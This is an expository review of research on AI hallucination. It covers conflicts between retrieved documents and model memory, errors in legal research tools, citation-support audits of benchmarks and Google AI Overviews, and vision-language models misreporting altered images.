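Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, cites an estimate that about a quarter of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), newer work by Zhang and Wu (2026) suggests that models still answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* also points out that documents often cover only part of a question. The model should then answer that part and decline the rest, but tests with one score per question cannot measure whether it does.

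### When the document and the memory disagree

A model's weights still shape its answer when a document is in the context, so the model may not follow the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) traces the conflict between context and memory to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers gave small models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Some heads raised the probability of London, the answer in the context, and others raised that of Warsaw, the answer learned in training. By strengthening or weakening a single head, the researchers could change how often the model followed the context.

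*ReDeEP* (Sun et al., 2024) found a similar division in models that answer from retrieved documents. Hallucinations were more likely when the attention heads that copy from the context contributed too little and the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual memory, contributed too much. This imbalance may explain why a model's answer can depart from a document in its context.

Whether a model follows a retrieved passage or what it learned in training also depends on how the passage is written. Setiawan recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages and found that models tended to give the answer they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues (2024) showed that this was largely because the replacements were crude. When the false passage was coherent and convincing, the models readily followed it.

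Setiawan's own experiment compares missing evidence with false evidence. He gave three small open models the same questions with different sets of passages. In one set, the answer was missing. In another, a passage gave a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, he replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage as it was. He told the models to use only the passages and to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

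When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions and abstained on the rest. When a passage contained the false answer, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and the set of questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name, 3% were correct, and about a third were neither.

Calling all of this confabulation seems harsh. A model instructed to rely on the passage has followed its instructions when it answers "Anne Archer", and the passage supports that answer even though it is false. The remaining third of the answers are better candidates for confabulation because they match neither the planted answer nor the truth. Users get the wrong name in either case. Instructing a model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient does not protect them when the passage contains enough evidence for a false answer.

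Setiawan also tried asking each question a second time without any passages. If the model confidently gave a different answer from memory, the system abstained. This cut the answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. That loss is unsurprising, because people supply documents when they do not trust the model's memory, and this check lets that memory block answers based on the documents. A less strict version used a separate model to test whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer. It kept more of the correct answers, but could not detect an error when the memory and the passage gave the same wrong answer.

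These were small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at spotting odd passages. But no model can detect a changed name in a single well-written passage unless it learned the correct name in training or can check another source.

### Earlier output that returns as a source

Many systems store what a model has written and later retrieve it, so one false statement can serve as evidence for another.

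*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu runs, which sends him regular digests of news and notes. A programming mistake put an error page in the store of material for a digest. The model treated the error page as news and wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and none of its automatic tests flagged it.

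Wu documented 22 hidden failures in one person's system over eight weeks. In four of them, a model turned stray error messages, old alerts or earlier summaries into confident fabrications. A single system can't show how common this is, but such errors may be preventable without changing the model. Wu's fixes include keeping error messages out of the context and labelling each text with its origin.

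Assistants that remember past conversations face a similar risk. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The assistant records this as a general fact, that ibuprofen is effective for headaches, and omits a warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later has a headache and asks about ibuprofen, the assistant retrieves the note as evidence.

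Ha and colleagues examined errors on questions that a set of long conversations did not contain enough information to answer. When a model answered one anyway, the error began in the notes in 97.7% of cases. Their method assigns each error to the earliest step that failed, which favours that finding. But an unsupported note is particularly hard to recover from. The context now appears to contain the answer, so nothing in it signals that the model should decline, and only someone who checks the original conversation can see that the answer is not there.

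### Research tools for lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools were among the first to present retrieval as a solution to hallucination. Casetext wrote that its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

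In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested these promises with 202 legal questions. They publicly registered the questions before testing so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Some were from bar exams, and others concerned overturned cases, differences between courts or simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. A few contained a false assumption for the tool to correct. The researchers scored the answers by hand. Another scorer, who had not seen those scores, rescored a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

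Magesh and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct answer without a source. The results in the version published by the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* were as follows.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
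|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than one in six |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so few complete answers. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, at 350 words on average, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement.

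All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the size of the effect is unclear because the researchers did not compare the same system with and without retrieval. They also told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it less likely to decline to answer.

Many of the errors came from misreading a relevant case. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not yet recovered any of the money lent. Westlaw's tool cited the case for the opposite rule. In another answer, it reported that a court had found a law unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was. Legal opinions set out both sides at length, so a passage that closely matches a question can contain the losing argument.

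The companies disputed the findings. LexisNexis, which had released a new version of its tool by then, said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. The answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard because *Luther v. Locke* exists. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results appeared. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the company said its own tests showed a lower rate and offered to help develop public benchmarks. It did not publish those tests.

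These figures are out of date, since both companies have replaced the products, and the best-known later test does not update them. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three specialised tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawSites (2025) reported that all four AI products scored within four points of one another and did better than the lawyers. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major company took part and then did not want its results made public.

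The test is good evidence that AI tools had become useful for legal research by late 2025, and that a general chatbot could perform about as well as specialised ones. It doesn't show how often the current products from Westlaw and LexisNexis hallucinate, or whether the lawyers made the same kind of errors.

Court records show that such errors still occur. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cited authorities were real, as the court observed in a passage quoted by LLRX, but the quotations from them were false and some of the legal arguments were misleading.

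## Citations that exist but do not support the claim

The briefs in *Farris* cited real cases, so someone had to read the opinions, not just look up the case names, to catch the false quotations. A reference failure is a citation to a source that does not exist or for which the model gives wrong details, such as the authors or year. A content failure is a citation to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. Web search should make reference failures much rarer, because a model can copy the title and address of a page it just retrieved. Content failures are harder to prevent, and readers are less likely to notice them.

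### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer can contain a dozen facts and get one wrong, so researchers usually split it into atomic claims and check each one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives an example from AI Overviews, the summaries with links that Google shows above its search results. One overview of the 2026 National Football League (NFL) draft gave its dates, city and broadcast channels, and the starting time of each round. A language model split this overview into 13 claims, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC." Each claim names the event so that it makes sense on its own.

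Splitting an overview into claims can also go wrong. The overview listed ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters, but the 13 claims leave out ESPN. When two people compared 100 overviews with the claims extracted from them, they found 24 faulty claims among 1,379, and 273 facts missing from the claims. Nobody checks the missing facts, so they count neither for nor against the system.

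A checker, usually another language model, then compares each claim with the text of the sources. Studies often report the share of claims that fail this check as the hallucination rate.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false claim with a correct reference. A model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared its models, covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation describes it correctly. But the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so the model made up the part about time-sensitive knowledge. Someone who knew the paper only by its title would probably have believed the claim.

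The sentence also described the questions as challenging, so it contains at least three facts, only one of which is wrong. The judge still counted the whole sentence as one failed claim. If it had split the sentence into three claims, two would have passed. Claims with more facts fail more often because one unsupported fact is enough to fail the whole claim. Suppose each fact has a one in ten chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A claim with one fact then fails 10% of the time, and a claim with three fails 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Two studies of the same answers could report very different rates just because they split the answers into claims differently.

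### A hard test with citations required

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to resemble real conversations on difficult subjects. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. Half of the research questions are about papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half about obscure papers with 5 to 30. After each answer, another language model asks a natural follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question on law, research or medicine comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

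The judge is built around GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It takes five claims from each answer and searches the web for the cited sources, up to five times per claim. It can download full texts, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages to compare with the claim. An older judge called SAFE reads only search-engine snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table or a footnote. In HalluHard, a claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails.

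Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads the whole answer and looks for software that doesn't exist. For example, an answer might call "read_jsonl" in pandas, a Python library that has no function of that name. One such invention fails the answer.

The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. GPT-5.2-thinking is the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers.

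| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The largest improvements were on research and medical questions. But the rate rose by three percentage points for Opus on programming and by two for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Increases that small could easily be chance, so they don't show that search did harm.

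Without search, the models had to supply references from memory, and a true statement with a wrong reference counted as a hallucination. The 60% rate for Opus therefore shows how unreliable its citations are when it cannot look anything up, but does not estimate how often it makes false statements about the world.

Both models came out in late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family. More reasoning helped less reliably. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot, while Opus's rate hardly changed between low and high settings. Models that reasoned more also made more claims and cited more references, which gave them more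 chances to make errors.

On legal, research and medical questions, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because models build on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the context. They counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first answers to research questions came up again later. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Repeating these references is the same kind of error as an assistant treating its own unsupported notes as evidence. But most of them did not come up again, so repetition can explain only part of the increase. In programming, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn, probably because those conversations narrow from a broad request to a single function or bug.

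### What search repaired

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
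| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |

We need the calculation because reference failures and content failures overlap. Fan and colleagues print the judge's instructions for legal cases and describe those for research and medicine as similar. Under the legal instructions, a claim whose reference fails also fails on content automatically, because it has no verified source to support it. The same rule seems to have applied to research questions, where Opus's content failure rate (83.9%) nearly matches its overall hallucination rate (84.0%). If so, subtracting the reference failures from the content failures gives the share of claims that cited a real, correctly described source that didn't support them.

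With search, the share of all claims that had a correct reference but were not supported by it halved for Opus and barely changed for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement on research questions therefore came from getting the references right. But search also gave many more claims a correct reference. Among claims with a correct reference, the proportion without support fell from about 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Opus, so search did help both models represent their sources.

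One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model can learn from a results page that a paper exists and what it is about, then cite it for details it has never seen. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. An encyclopaedia article is usually easy to open and states its facts plainly. Opus's advantage may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to represent correctly, and a specialist might still prefer GPT's sources.

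Without search, content failures were also more common than reference failures. Fan and colleagues suggest that this reflects what is on the web. The title of a well-known paper appears in thousands of bibliographies, but the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore learn the title far better than the content. The programming results fit this explanation, since models invented functions more often than whole packages.

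### How the judge makes mistakes

Two postgraduate students checked the judge by extracting and rating claims from ten answers to research questions. They had about 120 claims in common, and the work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The judge agreed with the students' final verdicts 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, so even careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. With so few claims, the judge's true agreement rate on content could be about six percentage points higher or lower. In a separate check of 100 claims about legal cases, one person agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% of those on content.

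Some of the judge's errors made models look worse than they were. It rejected a reference to a physics education paper because the citation listed pages 637–644 and the publisher's record listed 637–645. It also rejected a correct citation of *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* because its search did not confirm the volume and page numbers.

The judge was sometimes too strict about content and sometimes too lenient. One claim described advice from a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck and added sample questions for physics students, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The students accepted this as a fair account of her ideas, but the judge failed it because the questions are not in the book. The judge also accepted a claim that the court in a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" had set out a general rule for puns, but the person checking the claim found no such rule in the opinion.

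The judge's instructions also fail a claim if any part of it lacks full support. Whether this is too harsh depends on the unsupported detail. The sample questions for physics students would mislead hardly anyone, but relying on a legal rule that no court has stated could lose someone a case. Both count equally in the overall rate.

### Why short questions look almost solved

HalluHard's results seem hard to reconcile with those on SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA scores of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty, so little room for improvement remains.

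Long answers can be very accurate, so length alone does not explain the hallucinations in HalluHard's answers. On LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% even without search.

The kind of information matters more. Each SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer, so a model with search only has to find a page that states it and copy it. HalluHard questions require explanations that may draw on several sources, and many concern details found only deep in a specialised document. Models also tend to guess about obscure facts, as the theory of rare facts predicts.

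SimpleQA also gives full marks for a correct answer regardless of what the model cites, whereas HalluHard fails a correct statement if the cited source doesn't contain it. A model could therefore get 95% on SimpleQA and still fail on a third of its claims in HalluHard. Good scores on short questions are evidence that search helps models find facts, but only weak evidence that the citations in a longer answer are sound.

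Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results from a benchmark that scores search separately from grounding, which means keeping to a supplied document. With search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. On grounding, they scored 69.0%, 69.6% and 62.1%. The two parts use different questions, so the lower grounding scores don't prove that keeping to a document is harder than finding an answer. But they are more evidence that a model given the right text can still make claims the text doesn't support.

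### Everyday searches with Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult. Xu and colleagues studied more ordinary ones by submitting 55,393 trending searches to Google from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. About half concerned sport. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google says the overviews are generally free of the hallucinations found in other AI systems because its model writes them from retrieved web pages.

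The researchers extracted 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*; a source states this directly |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m.; the sources only imply it |
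| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one source gives 2024 and another 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the sources describe a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026; no source mentions AXS |

Altogether, 4.1% of the claims contradicted a cited page or had conflicting sources, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%. These results are much better than HalluHard's, though the questions were easier and the claims smaller.

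An overview contains 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, that figure would be about 22% for an overview of 13 claims, so they must cluster in certain overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

The 7.0% of claims labelled omitted may make the overviews look worse than they are. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, although the overviews often cited them. If a claim came from a YouTube video, the checker had no evidence for it and labelled it omitted. About 62% of the omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the omitted share would fall to about 2.7%. Xu and colleagues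 make the same generous assumption for claims labelled incorrect, which lowers the total share of unsupported claims from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The true figure is probably in between, since some of those claims must have lacked support on the unread pages too.

Pages that change quickly caused a similar problem. Google's overviews sometimes reported temperatures or school closures from live data, but the researchers captured the cited pages hours or days later, when the information had changed. Only 48% of claims about climate, a category with many weather searches, had support. This low figure reflects the timing of the study more than the quality of the overviews. The delay could also have inflated the number of claims labelled incorrect.

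A human check of the labels did not resolve these doubts. Two people reviewed 100 verdicts and agreed with 98, and in the other two the checker had rated the support too highly. But they worked from the same captured text as the checker, so they couldn't have noticed that the missing evidence was in a video.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the overviews' sources was largely independent of whether the claims had support, though they give no figure for the relationship. They rated websites' credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on the first page, but the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources.

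The conclusion is plausible because a credibility score describes a website, while support depends on whether the cited page contains the claim. A reliable article about the Moon mission doesn't help if the model misreports a loop around the Moon as an orbit. Good sources can also disagree, as *The Hollywood Reporter* and Netflix did about the year of *Good Grief*. Better sources make a faithful summary more likely to be true, but the model still has to summarise them faithfully.

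### Medical answers

A later audit of AI Overviews found far more unsupported statements. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians listed the points that a good answer to each question should make or avoid. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

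The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, most of them a paragraph or a bullet point. About half cited pages that the researchers could check. HallOumi, a classifier trained to decide whether a document supports a statement, found support for 47.1% of these. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. One overview answered a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. It advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

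HallOumi was stricter than people. Two coders checked 100 of its verdicts between them and found support for 67 statements, while HallOumi found it for 54. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported, and rejected 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. These two rates make it possible to estimate what people would have found in the full sample. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi's share should be

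0.761 × p + (1 − 0.909) × (1 − p)

The first part is the supported statements it marks correctly, and the second is the unsupported ones it marks as supported. Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving for p gives 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction rests on only 100 human verdicts. Even at the top of that range, nearly a third of the cited statements would lack support.

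The way the researchers handled unreadable pages may make the overviews look better supported than they were. When a statement cited an unreadable page, they counted the statement as supported if one of its readable pages supported it, and left it out of the count if none did. These statements could therefore raise the support rate but never lower it.

In this audit, about 43% of cited statements were unsupported after correction, compared with 11% of claims in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so this gap is not evidence that Google's overviews got worse between spring and autumn. The health questions averaged 44 words, and many described a complicated situation. Support was lower for complex questions (46.3%) than for simple ones (52.2%), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap on its own. Health was the best category in the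 earlier audit, with 94.8% of claims supported.

The methods probably explain much of the rest. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for that statement, so a correct claim with a misplaced link would pass in the first study and fail in the second. The studies also used different checkers. Oumi, the maker of HallOumi, found support for 67% of statements when it used that checker to test AI Overviews, in a test reported by *The New York Times*. The audit of medical answers used the stricter test of whether a reader who follows a link will find the evidence there. The audit of trending searches is better evidence of whether the overview as a whole goes beyond its sources.

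Agnoli and colleagues also asked whether better-supported overviews gave better medical answers. They used GPT-4.1 to grade each overview against the physicians' points. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, and omissions lost them far more points than errors did. Still, in 2,065 cases the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews in those cases contained at least one.

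The share of supported statements had almost no relationship to the combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01 overall and 0.06 among short questions. Overviews that cited no sources scored about as well as those that did, at 40.4% and 39.2%. The quality of the cited pages was only weakly related to the score, and the direction depended on how quality was measured. Errors by the classifier and the grader would make any real relationship look weaker, but a strong one should still have been visible.

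One possible explanation is that the cited pages are out of date or at odds with medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't improve the answer. Another is that Google's model answers largely from what it learned in training, in which case the retrieved pages have little effect on the advice. The system might also write an answer first and then look for pages that seem to match it. Links chosen that way would often be on the right topic without containing the claim, which is the pattern both audits and HalluHard found.

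Agnoli and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations using only Google's finished answers. They would need to compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval. If the advice stayed much the same, the citations would have had little influence on it.

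## Errors about images the model can see

Court opinions, web pages and search results all consist of words, as does most of what a language model learns from. Some researchers think this is the root cause of confabulation. In their view, a system that learns about the world only from descriptions can't compare them with the things they describe, and more documents only give it more descriptions.

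### The argument for sensory grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Harnad asked how the meanings of symbols could be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols". He answered that some words must connect directly to an ability to pick out the things they name. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and recognise the first zebra they meet.

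Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, applies similar reasoning to hallucination. He told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023 that large language models have "no idea of the underlying reality that language describes". In later talks he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, at two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. A large model gets about as much data from all its training text. LeCun concludes that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world.

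Liu and colleagues also blame hallucination on an inaccurate internal model of the world, but an inaccurate model does not by itself imply that the remedy is sensory input.

If models confabulate because they have no contact with the world, as the sensory argument holds, then a model that receives a photograph should stop making things up about what the photograph shows. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can be used to test this prediction.

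### How an image becomes input

A typical vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers describing what it contains. In an example from *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a picture of 336 × 336 pixels becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 × 14 pixels. Another component then converts the lists into the form in which the language model represents words (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*). The program usually places the results, called visual tokens, before the question, and the language model then writes its answer as it normally would.

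The language model has normally learned from an enormous amount of text before it processes any images. *BTS* (2026) points out that it remains a complete language model, so it can answer the same question with the visual tokens taken out. Each word of an answer therefore has two probabilities:

with the image: P(next token | image, question, answer so far)

without the image: P(next token | question, answer so far)

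The second probability estimates what the model expects from language alone. When the visual tokens carry a clear signal and the model gives it enough weight, the two probabilities differ and the answer is based on the picture. Otherwise the probabilities stay close, and the answer reflects what the model expects from language.

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5 a photograph of a baseball field and asked about two things that were not in it. The model correctly answered that there was no car, but it reported a sports ball. To see how this can happen, suppose that nine in ten photographs of baseball fields include a ball, so the odds of a ball are 9 to 1 before looking. A ball is tiny and might occupy a single square of the grid, so not finding one is only weak evidence that it is absent. If not finding a ball is three times as likely when there is none as when there is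 one, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and "yes" still has a probability of 75%. A car is rare on a baseball field and would fill many squares, so both the scene and the squares favour "no".

These numbers are invented, but they show that the error can occur even when the encoder works. Expectations are usually right about typical scenes but often wrong about exceptions. Li and colleagues connect this to the argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. The same weighing can make a model miss an object that is present. GPT-5 also failed to report a prominent train in a picture of an office.

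### Objects that ought to be there

Since 2018, researchers have measured how often models report objects that are not in an image. POPE, a test from 2023, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?", and many of its questions are easy for recent models. Li and colleagues took 50 questions on which GPT-5 and three open models scored between 96 and 100. They changed only the object in each question. For example, they asked whether a rural scene with a cow contained a sheep instead of a truck. Scores fell to about 60, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

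The pictures were the same, so their quality can't explain the drop. Some of the new objects that were present may have been harder to spot, but that doesn't apply to the absent ones. Fifty hand-picked questions give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports a similar pattern for objects absent from a picture. Models were accurate about objects chosen at random but less accurate about objects that often appear with the things pictured. For a baseball game, the random object was a statue and the most likely one was a baseball cap.

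A yes-or-no question names the object, but a model describing a whole picture must choose what to mention. Invented objects become more common towards the end of the description. The usual explanation is that uncertainty and mistakes accumulate with length. Zheng and colleagues tested whether something else was involved, using 500 photographs and three older models. They recorded how far through each description the invented objects appeared.

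In one test, Zheng and colleagues cropped each picture to its central third, which left fewer things to describe. In another, they added two sentences describing the picture to the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases, invented objects appeared earlier in the model's response. The researchers think that a model runs out of objects it can recognise, then adds things that fit to make the description complete and coherent.

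Cropping is better evidence for this than the two extra sentences, which also put more text before the answer, so an explanation based on length would predict the same shift. Cropping adds no text, although it can cut objects in half and make them harder to recognise. The inventions also weren't random. When the researchers worded the same task in five ways, about 70% of the invented objects they counted were ones that appeared in at least two answers about the same picture. The study makes a good case that context matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the increase is still due to length.

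### Familiar things with a part changed

Models make errors even about details that are easy to see, such as a fifth leg on a dog. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on images of well-known things that had been altered, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to a logo or a row to a chessboard. The models answered every question about the originals correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered versions and only 2% on animals with an extra leg. About three-quarters of all answers matched what is usually true, such as four legs for a dog.

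Some of those pictures, like the larger game boards, are also hard to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used mostly small numbers. Its 554 pairs of pictures include a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People saw each picture for only a few seconds, and their majority answers were 98.9% and 97.5% accurate.

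Of the models' wrong answers about altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number. Poor counting would have scattered the wrong answers more widely. The models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added. Saying that a three-legged dog has four legs closely resembles a scribe adding "no masses found", because in each case the output contains what such a scene or document normally contains.

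For *MissingBench-Verified*, a newer test on real photographs, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited out one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, in 452 images. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They then showed each model its own answer and a short report, in the style of an object detector, that the part had not been found, and asked it to reconsider.

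| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered photographs | Correct after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
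| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | not tested |

All nine models failed on the same 73 altered photographs. The figure for people is probably a little too high, because Luo and colleagues used the same three people's answers to decide which photographs to edit again, but it's still far above the models'. Five of the models did about as badly when asked to list every part they could see, so naming the part in the question was not what misled them.

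The report was always true for these photographs, but each model still made between 44% and 85% of its initial errors. Luo and colleagues did not test false reports, so the models might have improved partly because they tend to accept any report, true or false.

### Whether the information gets lost

The encoder may fail to pick up the missing spout or the extra leg, or the information may reach the language model but have too little influence on the answer. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. Vo and colleagues found that a probe could read the number of legs from image encoders with 95% accuracy, even though the full models almost never gave the right number.

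A probe on a small Qwen model also separated edited photographs from originals better than the model's own answers did. But Luo and colleagues warn that the probe may have detected traces of the editing. The result is hard to rely on because a probe applied to a part of the picture far from the edit did just as well as one applied to the missing part.

Alzahrani and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to the parts of the image it had to count. This raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 percentage points without adding any information, so the model had been underusing some of the evidence already available to it. The gain was small, however, so this fix leaves most of the problem unexplained.

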